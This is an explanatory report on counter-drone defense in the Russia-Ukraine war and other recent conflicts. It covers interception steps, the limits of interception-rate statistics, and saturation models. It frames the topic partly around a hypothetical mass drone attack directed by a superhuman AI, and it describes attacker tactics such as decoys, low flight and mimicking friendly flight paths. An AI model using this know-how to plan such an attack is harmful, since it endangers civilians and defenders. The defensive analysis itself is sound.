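# Counter-drone defenses and military adaptation against mass drone attack

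## Attack drones and the steps of a defense

Counter-drone defense means finding hostile uncrewed aircraft and stopping them, or limiting the damage when they get through. The Islamic State group began using drones against US forces on a small scale in 2016. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to drone use on a much larger scale. Russia launched about 6,500 long-range drones in March 2026 alone, according to Ukrainian air force data in Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026). Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average during 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews.

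The defenders' record also bears on the more speculative question of whether organized human militaries could blunt a mass drone attack directed by a superhuman AI. "Superhuman AI" means a system that plans, coordinates and designs better than the best human staffs but has to obey the same physics. To "blunt" an attack is to keep damage below the level at which armed forces and essential services stop working, even if some drones get through.

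The evidence comes from several quite different wars. Most of it is from Russia and Ukraine, because both sides have attacked and defended with drones on a very large scale for years. In the Red Sea, the Houthi movement in Yemen sent drones and missiles against ships from late 2023, while other Iranian-backed groups attacked US bases in Iraq and Syria, usually with one or two drones at a time. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, traces both campaigns. Israel has faced drones from Yemen and from Iran, including a large strike of drones and missiles in April 2024. The 2026 Iran war brought Iranian Shahed drones to the Gulf. India and Pakistan used drones against each other in their short conflict in May 2025.

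### Long-range and short-range attack drones

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies to its target and explodes on it. The best-known long-range model is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. "Shahed-type drone" covers the Iranian family and its Russian versions. The Shahed-136 looks like a small airplane with a triangular wing, and its propeller engine is loud enough that Ukrainians call it a "moped". It originally flew at about 170 km/h, and Russia later raised its speed above 200 km/h, according to Reuters. Newer jet-powered versions are much faster. Russia has also given the Shahed-136 bigger warheads. The smaller Shahed-131 carries a 15 kg warhead about 900 km.

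Molloy calls such drones "effectively low-cost cruise missiles". They hit power stations, fuel depots, factories and air bases hundreds of kilometers behind the front. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that a Russian-built one costs about $35,000. Ukraine has its own long-range drones and has tested some at ranges above 3,000 km. Russia also mixes cheap decoy drones such as the Gerbera into its attacks to draw fire and confuse sensors.

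Most Shahed-type drones follow a route that the launch crew programs before takeoff. A satellite-navigation receiver gives the drone its position. When the satellite signal fails, inertial sensors estimate the position from the drone's accelerations and turns, and the estimate becomes less accurate the longer the drone relies on it. Because these drones need no instructions in flight, they have no control link for defenders to cut and give off few radio signals to detect. Russia has begun to add control links to some of them, partly through mesh networks in which the drones relay signals to one another. But the commander of a Ukrainian interception company said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) that controllable Shaheds were still a small share of the total.

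An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, whose pilot wears goggles and sees what its camera sees. A radio link carries commands to the drone and video back, and the drone's range depends heavily on that link. One of Molloy's interviewees said that an off-the-shelf Mavic, a commercial camera drone, can fly 3 km, and that better antennas and signal boosters extend this to about 15 km out and 15 km back if nobody is jamming. Fiber-optic drones, which trail a thin glass fiber instead of using radio, typically operated at 15 to 25 km in January 2026. FPV pilots attack individual vehicles, gun crews, trenches and soldiers on foot, and can aim for a weak point such as an open hatch.

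Several types fall between these two. A loitering munition, such as the Russian Lancet, circles over an area until an operator or its own software finds a target. Heavy multirotor drones drop bombs of up to 15 kg and return to reload. Reconnaissance drones carry no warhead, but they find targets for other weapons, so armies put much effort into shooting them down too. The US military sorts these drones into five groups by weight and altitude. In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Watling and Bronk (2024) consider the groups operationally unhelpful. They argue that a defender needs to know a drone's mission, which its size, speed and altitude do not reliably reveal.

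### One interception, step by step

To stop an attack drone before it does harm, defenders have to detect, track and identify it, assign a weapon to it, engage it and confirm the result. Pettyjohn and Campbell list much the same steps, which the military calls the "kill chain", and say that defenders usually have to complete them all "in a matter of minutes". The case below is the most common one in Ukraine in 2026, a crew defending against a propeller-driven Shahed with interceptor drones, which are built to ram other drones or explode beside them.

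The crew has three or four members: a pilot, a navigator who tracks the target, a technician who prepares the interceptor for launch and an engineer who arms it. They take up position before the Shaheds enter Ukrainian airspace. Each crew works in a fixed zone and receives data from a radar assigned to that zone.

Detection is often the hardest step. Ukraine listens for the drone's engine with a network of microphones, 14,000 of them as reported by the defense publisher Janes. Its radars can detect a Shahed tens of kilometers away and measure its height. At 200 km/h the drone covers 20 km in six minutes, so each kilometer of detection range gives the crew about 18 seconds. Flying low shortens this warning time. The same company commander told Ukrainska Pravda that Shaheds now sometimes come in at 100 meters, behind trees and folds in the ground, and can be almost overhead without having appeared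 on radar.

To track a drone, defenders need a series of detections that shows its course, speed and altitude, and they have to pass the track from one sensor's area to the next. Microphones are cheap and good at raising the alarm, but a single one gives only a direction, and even several together report too late to aim a weapon. According to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, Ukraine solved much of this problem by combining microphones with mobile spotting teams and a digital map that all air defense units share. For an interceptor crew, the radar must also track the interceptor, because the navigator has to guide it to the drone.

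Identification means working out what the object is and whose it is, partly from how it behaves. Watling and Bronk explain that a drone flying low on a set course and transmitting constantly is probably an FPV drone on its way to a target, while one that keeps a steady course at speed and transmits little is probably a long-range attack drone. A crew can also tell at once from a Shahed's speed on radar whether it has a jet engine. During an exercise in the United States in March 2024, the two researchers watched a counter-drone system misidentify every friendly soldier's personal radio as a drone and knock out the squadron's communications.

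Someone then has to assign a weapon. In Ukraine, situation centers do this, with data from dozens of radars and representatives of the different units in one room. They can send a mobile fire group (a small vehicle-borne team with machine guns, light cannon or shoulder-fired missiles) to a point on the drone's projected path, pass the target to an interceptor crew, or call on a helicopter or fighter jet. The choice depends on which units are within reach and which munitions they can spare, since a long-range missile could shoot down the drone but may be needed for a more dangerous target later that night.

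How long an engagement takes depends first on the launch. A crew can launch an interceptor with rotors within a minute of setting it on the pad. A fixed-wing interceptor needs a catapult and about 15 minutes of preparation, and reloading the catapult takes about another 15 minutes, so crews mostly keep this type for slow reconnaissance drones. The soldiers told Reuters that once a Shahed appears on their radar, the crew has only a few minutes before it moves out of range. Radar guides the interceptor to the right area, and then the pilot must find the Shahed by eye through the onboard camera, close in from behind, and ram it or detonate nearby. Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, an opinion piece by an analyst at the Ukrainian military charity Come Back Alive, stresses that radar cannot do the pilot's part, so fog, rain and low cloud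 can make an interception fail even when the crew does everything else right.

The time an interceptor needs to catch a Shahed from behind is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. According to Moskalenko, Ukrainian developers had to make their interceptors only 30 km/h faster than the older Shaheds. At that margin, a pilot who starts 2 km behind needs four minutes to catch up, compared with 72 seconds at a margin of 100 km/h. An interceptor with rotors has a small battery and may have no power left for a second attempt, so crews try to meet the drone near its route and avoid a long pursuit.

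The last step is to confirm whether the drone has been destroyed, so the crew knows whether to attack again. A hit isn't enough, because a Shahed that only loses a wing or veers off course can still fall on a building and explode. Interceptor pilots therefore aim for the warhead at the front of the Shahed, since an explosion in the air is certain to destroy the drone.

Automation may shorten part of this chain. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Ukraine's defense minister announced a successful combat test, in the Kharkiv region, of an interceptor system that automates 95% of the process. The operator still picks the target and gives the order, and software then flies the interceptor, recognizes the Shahed and carries out the strike. The 95% figure comes from the ministry and covers only the process from launch onward. The crew still depends on the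 sensors and the shared map to know that a drone is coming.

### Soft kill, hard kill and passive protection

Soft kill stops a drone by disrupting its signals. Jamming drowns out the radio link or the satellite-navigation signal, and spoofing feeds the receiver a false position. Hard kill stops a drone by physically damaging it. Watling and Bronk divide hard kill into gunfire, maneuvering interceptors (missiles and interceptor drones), and directed energy (lasers and high-power microwaves).

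Hard kill and soft kill both act at the engagement step, but they depend differently on the steps before it. A gunner or an interceptor pilot needs a precise track of one particular drone. A jammer can cover an area for long periods, so it may turn aside drones that nobody has assigned to it. Its success is harder to confirm, however, because a drone that wanders off course leaves no visible explosion. Soft kill also works only on drones that depend on the signal being disrupted. Even so, Watling and Bronk think it worth having everywhere, because it forces the attacker to buy better electronics and leaves fewer drones for the guns and interceptors. Dazzling a drone's camera with a low-powered laser fits neither category well, because it neither damages the drone nor disrupts a radio signal.

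Passive protection reduces damage without stopping the drone in flight, and it works at both the start and end of the defensive sequence. Camouflage, dispersal and dummy equipment interfere with the attacker's search for targets. Nets, cages, concrete shelters and earth walls protect targets when the defenders have failed to engage a drone or have chosen not to. Good identification makes that choice possible. A defender short of ammunition who recognizes a type of drone that a roof will stop can save the ammunition for one that would get through. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that passive measures are essential because no air defense can give complete protection all the time.

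Armies also strike drone control stations, launch crews and factories. This removes drones before the first step of the defense begins, but it requires intelligence and long-range weapons that a unit under attack seldom has.

### A city, a road and an air base

Defenders carry out the same six steps very differently depending on what they are protecting. Ukrainian doctrine separates defending territory from defending forces, and treats long-range attack drones and front-line drones as different problems.

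Depth is a great advantage in defending a city. A Shahed bound for Kyiv or Lviv crosses a long stretch of Ukrainian territory, and crews along the way can each try to shoot it down, so a large group shrinks before it arrives. RUSI attributes this approach to the short range of interceptor drones. An attacker can fly around them if they are all in one place, and covering every possible approach in strength would take many thousands. Depth also gives civilians time to take shelter. By 2025, according to the Kyiv Post, anyone with a phone could use public reports to follow incoming aircraft almost in real time. A small country, or one with its main cities near the border, would have far less warning time.

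A truck on a road near the front has no defensive depth. At 60 km/h, the speed one of Molloy's interviewees gave for a fiber-optic drone, an FPV drone crosses the last 300 meters in 18 seconds. In that time the people in the truck have to do everything that a situation center and several crews do for a city. Pilots also land drones near a route and wait for traffic, so the drone may not be in the air when the truck sets out. Watling and Bronk estimate that most active radars can be detected from 50% farther away than they can detect a drone, and a radar that gives away its position attracts fire. Front-line units therefore rely on sensors that emit no signal, on small jammers, and on passive protection. Molloy writes that by 2024 large parts of the Ukrainian front had become no-go areas for supply convoys, and some brigades began delivering ammunition and food by heavy drone at night.

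An air base cannot move, and the attacker knows exactly where it is. Unless it is close to the front, the main threat is cruise and ballistic missiles, along with long-range drones. Drone defenses at a base must therefore also protect the missile batteries from attack and keep them from wasting scarce ammunition on cheap targets. Defenders can install heavy equipment with a large power supply, and most small drones lack the range to reach the base unless someone secretly brings them close. But identification is harder than almost anywhere else, because friendly aircraft and drones come and go all day. Watling and Bronk describe how Iran's Revolutionary Guards exploited this at a US base in Jordan by having an attack drone follow the flight path of a returning American drone, so that the defenders mistook the attack drone for one of their own.

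## What an interception rate measures

The interception rate is the share of launched drones that the defender reports as shot down or suppressed. Leakage is the number or share of drones that get through. In Ukraine, crews confirm which drones they stopped, and the Air Force adds up their reports and publishes the total.

On the morning of November 29, 2026, for example, Ukraine's Air Force reported that Russia had launched 140 drones since the previous evening and that Ukrainian units had shot down or suppressed 101, according to UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026). That is an interception rate of 72% and a leakage of 39 drones. The Air Force also recorded strikes at 27 locations and falling debris at 13 others. The number of drones that leaked through need not match the number of locations struck, because a drone can miss, two can hit the same building,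 and several were still in the air at the time of the count. None of these numbers measures how much explosive arrived, which depends on the size of the warheads.

### Ukraine's record since February 2025

The *Ukraine Air War Monitor* is a monthly newsletter that the civil society platform Kyiv Dialogue publishes with the analyst Marcus Welsch and Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Welsch (2026) explains in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* that he takes launches from the Air Force's reports, adds damage data from regional administrations, and checks the result against other open sources. Where nobody gives a definite number, he uses the lowest plausible estimate. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) provides a second series, which lists launches and interceptions for every month of 2025.

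The table below combines the two with later figures. For January and February 2026, it uses a defense ministry rate that covers missiles as well as drones, from Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). The March launch count comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted over 90% of drones in March* (2026). The October 2026 row, from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), excludes decoys. The November row includes them and comes from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) by Owl Insight, a pseudonymous blog that adds up the Air Force's daily reports.

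| Month | Drones launched | Interception rate | Leakage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | 3,904 | 98% | 90 | Welsch; launches from Anokhin |
| Mar 2025 | 4,198 | 91% | 377 | Anokhin |
| Apr 2025 | 2,422 | 84% | 379 | Anokhin |
| May 2025 | 4,003 | 82% | 714 | Anokhin |
| Jun 2025 | 5,438 | 86% | 760 | Anokhin |
| Jul 2025 | 6,297 | 89% | 723 | Anokhin |
| Aug 2025 | 4,128 | 84% | 680 | Anokhin |
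| Sep 2025 | 5,643 | 87% | 737 | Anokhin |
| Oct 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,077 | Welsch |
| Nov 2025 | 5,447 | 84% | 884 | Welsch; launches from Anokhin |
| Dec 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 987 | Welsch |
| Jan 2026 | no figure | 82.5%, with missiles | no figure | Euromaidan Press |
| Feb 2026 | 5,059 | 85.6%, with missiles | no figure | Euromaidan Press; launches from Welsch |
| Mar 2026 | 6,463 | 90% | 671 | Welsch; launches from Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
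| Apr 2026 | 6,583 | 89% | 722 | Welsch |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 | Welsch |
| Jun 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 571 | Welsch |
| Jul 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 | Welsch |
| Oct 2026 | 6,473, without decoys | 75% | 1,614 | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| Nov 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 | Owl Insight |

No rate is given for August and September 2026 because calculating one requires the number of launches as well as the number of interceptions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026), for instance, lists 2,722 propeller-driven and 1,935 jet-powered Shaheds shot down. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), data journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty, tracked weekly launches and interceptions in *A war of drones*. They found that the gap between the two began to widen in June 2026, when Russia started sending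 jet-powered Shaheds in large numbers.

The interception rate fell from 98% in February 2025 to 80% in October, and the number of drones getting through rose twelvefold, from 90 to 1,077. The share getting through grew about ninefold, and Russia also launched a third more drones. Kyiv Dialogue called October's rate the worst since the beginning of 2024. When the rate is high, each percentage point makes a large difference to how many drones get through. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* puts one point at about 75 drones a month at the volume of May 2026.

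The table's rows use slightly different counting methods, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. For October 2025, Anokhin lists 989 drones as getting through, while Welsch lists 1,077. For March 2026, subtracting the ministry's interceptions from its launches gives 630, compared with Welsch's 671. Anokhin calls the drones that got through "hits". In every month, his interceptions and hits add up exactly to launches, so his table has no separate category for drones that got through but crashed in a field.

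### The 95% figure of spring 2026

The 95% rate that Ukrainian officials spoke of in the spring of 2026 was a target, so it is compatible with the Monitor's rate of 91.5% for May. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's March report described 95% as a War Plan goal for missiles and drones together, and Welsch also lists it as the ministry's objective. Defenders had come close to it in single attacks, such as the 94.6% that the ministry reported for March 24.

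A different count of launches would not close the gap. Texty counted 8,100 long-range drones in May, about 600 more than the Monitor, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), a summary of Texty's analysis on the news site Censor.net. Even if Ukraine had stopped all the extra drones, the rate would have been only about 92%. The damage reports also suggest a rate below 95%. At 95%, about 375 of the Monitor's 7,503 drones would have got through, but the Monitor recorded 458 places hit.

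In November 2026 the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse said on television that Ukraine was intercepting 95 to 99% of conventional attack drones, and had intercepted almost 99% in the latest large attack (UNN, *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones*, 2026). For the week of November 22 to 28, the General Staff gave a rate of 91% for all drones other than jet-powered Shaheds (UA.News, *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*).

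### Places hit and explosive weight

In April 2026, 722 drones got through and the Monitor counted 595 targets hit. The other 127 drones may not all have missed, but Welsch reads the figures roughly that way and argues that Russian accuracy is declining. He estimates that 17% of the drones that got through in April missed, and 25% in May, compared with 2% in the autumn of 2025.

However, several drones can hit the same place, so the number of places hit can understate the number of drones that hit something. In December 2025, 1,052 drones and missiles got through. According to Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*, 130 of them missed and the remaining 920 or so struck 420 different targets, more than two per target. Some of April's 127 "missing" drones may therefore have hit something that another drone had already hit. The percentages also don't quite match the Monitor's own counts.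 In October 2025, 1,077 drones got through and 979 places were listed as hit, a gap of 9%, not 2%. The fall in recorded hits from 979 in October to 458 in May is large enough to take seriously, but the exact trend in accuracy is much less certain, especially since Ukraine restricts reporting of damage and some hits probably never enter the public record.

Even careful sources can count drones that get past defenses as hits. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, attributes 160 additional drone hits on infrastructure in July 2026 to the fall in the interception rate from 90.1% to 86.8%. The 160 is the 3.3-point fall multiplied by July's 4,861 launches, so it is an estimate of how many more drones got through, and some of those would have missed.

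The Monitor estimates the explosive weight delivered by adding up the typical payload of every drone and missile that got through. This total can fall even when the drone interception rate worsens, as in December 2025, when it fell by 12% because fewer missiles got through. It can also rise when fewer drones get through. Between April and May 2026, the number of drones that got through fell from 722 to 634, but the payload rose from 44 to 60 tonnes because Russia fired more missiles, whose warheads weigh 400 to 500 kg. In July 2026 Russia sent 15% fewer drones than in June, but the payload doubled to about 87 tonnes. Welsch attributes only 28% of July's destruction to drones.

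The drone interception rate is not a reliable measure of safety. In May 2026, Ukraine had its best monthly rate since February 2025, yet the United Nations human rights office counted at least 274 civilians killed and 1,763 injured, the most casualties in any month for four years, as Welsch reports. Those casualties came from all weapons, so they do not show that drone defense had failed, but they do show that the drone rate measures only a small part of the whole attack.

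A defense's success also depends on what the drones and missiles that get through hit, and how fast people can repair the damage. Russian attacks in the winter of 2025–26 damaged 9 gigawatts of Ukrainian generating capacity. By the spring Ukraine had restored about 4 gigawatts, according to Welsch. A country that can tolerate a certain rate of hits for a month may not be able to tolerate it for a whole winter if the damage accumulates faster than the repairs.

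### Decoys and jet-powered Shaheds

Most of Ukraine's published rates count decoys among the drones launched. In December 2025 Russia sent 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones, built to do serious damage, and the rest were decoys. Anokhin puts the number that got through that month at 886. If they were all strike drones, Ukraine stopped only 71% of the strike drones. If decoys got through just as often as strike drones, it stopped 83%. The figure could be higher still if crews recognized decoys and deliberately let them pass.

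Excluding decoys from the count would not solve the problem. Russia sends them to draw fire, so shooting one down does part of what Russia wanted, even though it is recorded only as a success. Anokhin adds that some decoys carry small warheads or film the defenses, and the defense ministry lists the Gerbera with attack drones. The share of decoys also tends to rise in mass attacks, while strike drones can make up 80% of the total in small, targeted ones. A higher interception rate on a night of mass attack may therefore partly reflect a larger share of decoys.

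Counting decoys can change the interception rate by several percentage points. For October 2026, the Armed Forces of Ukraine reported 4,859 Shahed-type drones destroyed out of 6,473 launched, or 75%, without counting decoys. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) gives the Air Force's tally for the same month as 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 4,455 other drones, a category that includes Gerbera and Parodiya decoys. That total of 7,143 is 2,284 higher. If all the extra drones were decoys and no other decoys were launched, including them would make the rate 7,143 out of 8,757, or almost 82%, even though the same number of Shaheds got through. The rise in the table from 75% in October to 82% in November is therefore no evidence that Ukraine's defense improved.

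The mix of propeller-driven and jet-powered Shaheds affects the total too. In October Ukraine destroyed 89% of conventional Shaheds and 66% of jet-powered ones. If *j* is the share of jets among the drones launched, the overall rate is

0.89 × (1 − *j*) + 0.66 × *j*.

The table below holds both class rates fixed and changes only the share of jets.

| Share of jets | Overall interception rate | Leakage per 1,000 launched |
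|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.7% | 133 |
| 30% | 82.1% | 179 |
| 60% | 75.2% | 248 |

The overall rate falls from about 87% to 75%, and leakage nearly doubles, even though crews are no worse at stopping either kind of drone. October's 75% rate corresponds to a jet share of about 61%. Russia shifted toward jet-powered drones within a few months. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, which would be roughly 6% and 31% of the Monitor's launches.

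The lower total reflects a real increase in the drones getting through, and Russia chose the mix that lets them. But the rates for each class of drone are more useful for finding the weak point. In the last full week of November, 255 jet-powered Shaheds got through, compared with roughly 70 other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Jets were nearly 60% of the drones launched and almost 80% of those that got through. Better defenses against propeller-driven drones could have reduced the number getting through by only a small part.

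### Jammed drones and falling debris

Ukraine's totals combine drones that crews shot down with drones that electronic warfare units suppressed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine points out that electronic warfare saves scarce interceptor missiles, which is a good reason to count it. But a jammed drone can still explode where it comes down, and successful jamming is harder to confirm than a physical hit. The published totals do not separate the two groups, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the interception rate comes from electronic warfare.

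Debris from drones that crews have shot down causes a similar problem, because an interception rate counts those drones as stopped. The November 29 report lists debris at 13 locations in addition to the 27 that drones struck. In *Sept. 25 2026*, Stefan Korshak (2026), a war reporter in Kyiv, describes a late September attack in which Ukraine shot down 219 of 282 drones, with hits at 13 locations and debris at 10. The Air Force does not say how much damage the debris did, and a burned field and a burned apartment each count as one location.

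### A count made by one side in a war

The Ukrainian Air Force supplies both numbers used to calculate the interception rate, launches and interceptions. It has an interest in looking effective and good military reasons to withhold details that would help Russia judge its attacks.

Korshak found one case where he could not reconcile the official account with local reports. The Air Force said that Russia had launched four Kalibr cruise missiles and that Ukraine had shot down one. Local sources, mostly emergency services, reported that five Kalibrs had hit the city of Kryvyi Rih alone. People on the ground may have misidentified the missiles, and the case does not involve drones, but it shows that launch counts can be wrong as well as kill counts.

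Welsch acknowledges irregularities in Ukraine's missile reporting. He says his figures stay within 10% of other open sources, often within 3%, and differ by 1.6% from a Center for Strategic and International Studies count covering more than two years. This agreement suggests that he compiled the data accurately, but it is weaker evidence that the Air Force's reports are reliable, because two databases that both start from those reports would repeat any errors in them. He also thinks reports during intense attacks may be incomplete and real interception rates may be higher by less than 5%.

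Official counts can also cover different attacks. Owl Insight's figures imply about 5,980 launches in October 2026, fewer than the 7,143 drones the Air Force says it stopped. The blog covers night-time attacks, but Russia now also attacks heavily by day. On November 1, Ukraine stopped 280 drones during the day, and Russia launched another 193 that night, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026).

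Published interception rates also leave out drones used at the front. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026) reports that the Air Force suspects Russia of sending more Shaheds to the front line, where they are harder to intercept. The Monitor counts attacks on cities and civilian targets, so its rate excludes these Shaheds. There is no published rate for small front-line drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its forces neutralized more than 43,000 of them in October but does not give the number Russia launched.

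The Air Force's figures still deserve some trust. It kept publishing them when they were bad, including the fall to 80% in October 2025, and the number of places hit moved broadly in the same direction. Changes of five or ten points within one series are probably real. The exact level is less reliable, and comparing two series requires checking what each one includes.

### What Russia publishes about its own defense

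Russia's defense ministry announces how many Ukrainian drones it has shot down, usually once for the night and once for the day. Its reports add up to 19,105 in October 2026 and 15,848 in November, according to Owl Insight. The ministry's highest claim for a 12-hour period in November was 1,441, and it claimed more than 1,000 in five such periods.

The Russian ministry does not publish how many drones got through, and Ukraine does not publish how many it launches. Calculating an interception rate requires one of those numbers. If 1,000 drones had got through in November, Russia's claimed 15,848 kills would mean a rate of 94%. If 5,000 had got through, the rate would be 76%. The 17% fall in claimed kills from October to November could mean that Russia stopped a smaller share of the drones or that Ukraine sent fewer. Owl Insight considers the Russian data heavily manipulated, because people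 keep posting images of targets being hit while the ministry reports only successes. The images prove that some drones got through, but they do not show whether, or by how much, the ministry inflates its count of kills.

Confirmed strikes give a minimum count of Russia's failures to intercept. Welsch has collected more than 1,500 successful Ukrainian strikes on Russia and Russian-occupied territory since 2023, each with a date, a location and a verified source. The database has as many strikes for the first half of 2026 as for all of 2025. But it cannot supply the missing leakage figure, because it records strikes rather than individual drones, and one strike may involve dozens of drones. It also includes missiles, and Welsch does not claim that it is complete.

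The strikes do show that Ukraine can repeatedly reach important targets deep inside Russia. By early July 2026 its drones had hit a refinery in Omsk, about 2,500 km behind the front. Between July 18 and early August Ukraine struck at least 20 sites of Wildberries, a large Russian online retailer, and the goods destroyed by the end of July were worth more than €2 billion, according to press reports that Welsch collected. He also describes fuel shortages in Russia and growing numbers of troops and weapons tied down far behind the front. Ukraine can reach these targets partly because it has spent years attacking Russian air defense positions, which Welsch argues opened corridors for later strikes. Because Russia's defenses were themselves under attack, even a Russian interception rate based on complete data would be hard to compare with Ukraine's.

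## Saturation and exhaustion

Ordinary leakage happens at a constant rate. If each drone has a 10% chance of getting through, about 10 get through out of 100 and about 40 out of 400, and the interception rate is about 90% both times. Saturation begins when more drones arrive at once than the defense can engage in the time available. Crews then have to leave some drones alone, and the interception rate falls as the attack grows. Exhaustion happens over days or months as the defense runs out of ammunition, interceptors or rested crews, so the interception rate can fall even if the attacks stay the same size.

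Saturation and exhaustion should look different in a record of nightly attacks. Under saturation, the interception rate drops on the heaviest nights and recovers when the attacks get smaller. Under exhaustion, it stays low even on light nights until supplies arrive or crews rest. A falling monthly average isn't enough to tell them apart, and it can also have another cause, such as Russia's switch to jet-powered Shaheds.

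### How many drones a defense can engage

The number of engagements a defense can complete depends on how many crews or weapons it has, how long a drone stays within their reach, and how long each engagement takes:

*E* = *n* × *T* / *t*

Here *n* is the number of firing units, *T* is the time a drone spends in range, and *t* is the time one unit needs for one engagement. Suppose *N* drones arrive together, each engagement succeeds with probability *p*, and the defense makes at most one attempt per drone. The expected number of drones that get through is then

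*N* − *p* × min(*N*, *E*).

As long as *N* is smaller than *E*, a constant share of the drones gets through. Beyond that point, every additional drone gets through.

In an illustrative example, twenty crews defend a belt 30 km deep, and each engagement takes 5 minutes and succeeds 70% of the time. A propeller-driven Shahed flying at 185 km/h crosses the belt in 9.7 minutes, enough time for nearly two engagements per crew, or about 39 in total. A jet-powered Shahed flying at 500 km/h crosses it in 3.6 minutes, enough for 0.7 engagements per crew, or about 14 in total.

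| Drones arriving together | Leakage at 185 km/h | Leakage at 500 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |
| 20 | 6 (30%) | 10 (50%) |
| 40 | 13 (32%) | 30 (75%) |
| 80 | 53 (66%) | 70 (87%) |
| 160 | 133 (83%) | 150 (94%) |

The estimate of 14 engagements is generous for the faster drone, which is in range for only 3.6 minutes. A crew that needs the drone in range for the full five minutes cannot finish even one engagement, so the defense reaches 14 only if many crews assign the target and launch before the drone enters the belt. Early warning can therefore make up for some of the time lost to a faster drone.

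The table also assumes that all the drones enter the belt together. If they arrive in a steady stream lasting *W* minutes, the crews have *T* + *W* minutes to engage them. In an hour, the same 20 crews could make about 280 engagements against propeller-driven drones, so a stream of 80 would not come close to saturating them. A nightly total is therefore poor evidence of saturation without a count of how many drones reached the same area within the same few minutes.

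Spare capacity also lets crews try again after a miss. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, two attempts stop 91% of the drones. As an attack grows, crews first lose the time for second attempts, and the interception rate falls from 91% toward 70%. Drones start to pass unengaged only after that. The interception rate of a defense near its limit would therefore decline well before the defense collapsed.

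Exhaustion limits *E*, because crews cannot make more engagements than they have interceptors, however much time they have. A defense that starts with 1,000 interceptors, receives 100 a day and uses 300 a night has none left after the fifth night. From then on it can make only 100 engagements a night. Fatigue also limits *E*, because tired crews take longer over each engagement or have to come off duty.

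### Ukraine's heaviest nights in February 2026

Russia launched 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026, including around 400 on each of four nights. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* reports that Ukraine intercepted at least 89% of the drones on each of those nights, compared with an average of 87% for the month. At most about 176 of the roughly 1,600 drones launched on the four nights therefore got through. About 658 got through over the whole month, which leaves at least 482 for the other 24 nights, an interception rate of at most about 86%. Ukraine thus did slightly better on its heaviest nights than on the rest. If 400 drones a night had been enough to saturate the country's defense as a whole, the rate should have dropped.

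Spare capacity is the most natural explanation. Over a ten-hour night, 400 drones is 40 an hour across all of Ukraine. Ukraine had also been adding interceptor drones since late 2025, and by February they accounted for about a third of the drones it stopped. Welsch concludes that Ukraine can keep its air defense effective under heavy pressure. He also suspects that Russia sent fewer waves of more than 400 drones than in the previous autumn because the large numbers had not helped it get through Ukraine's defenses.

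Decoys may inflate the 89%, as they do the monthly rates. About 63% of February's drones were Shahed-type. On a night with 400 drones in the same mix, Ukraine would have stopped 83% of the Shaheds even if all 44 drones that got through were Shaheds. Decoys could therefore hide a decline of several percentage points, or more if Russia used a larger share of them on those nights, but hardly a collapse.

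Geography may matter more. Welsch found that February's rates ranged from 72% to 94%, depending on how and where Russia attacked. The largest waves may have crossed much of the country on their way to well-defended cities, while smaller attacks hit places near the border where few crews could engage them. If so, the high rates on heavy nights partly reflect where the drones went and are weaker evidence of how many drones a given group of crews can handle.

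Saturation can also happen in one place without showing up in the national interception rate. Suppose 40 of 400 drones converge on a single town, whose crews stop only half of them, while crews elsewhere stop 336 of the other 360. The national rate is still 89%. Welsch reports that Russia concentrates waves on individual points, and that this often puts the air defense positions there at risk. Ukraine then has to protect those positions, which leaves it short elsewhere. A local defense could well break this way, but Welsch does not identify a night in February when one did.

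A low nightly rate isn't enough to identify such a night. The 72% rate on November 29, 2026, was more likely due to the large share of jet-powered drones at that time, since the attack was only about a third as large as those on February's heavy nights. To find a local break, an analyst would need to know how many drones reached each area, when they arrived, and how many the crews there engaged. Ukraine may soon have such records. At the end of February, its defense minister announced an electronic review system that will analyze flight paths, launch sites and interceptor positions after night attacks.

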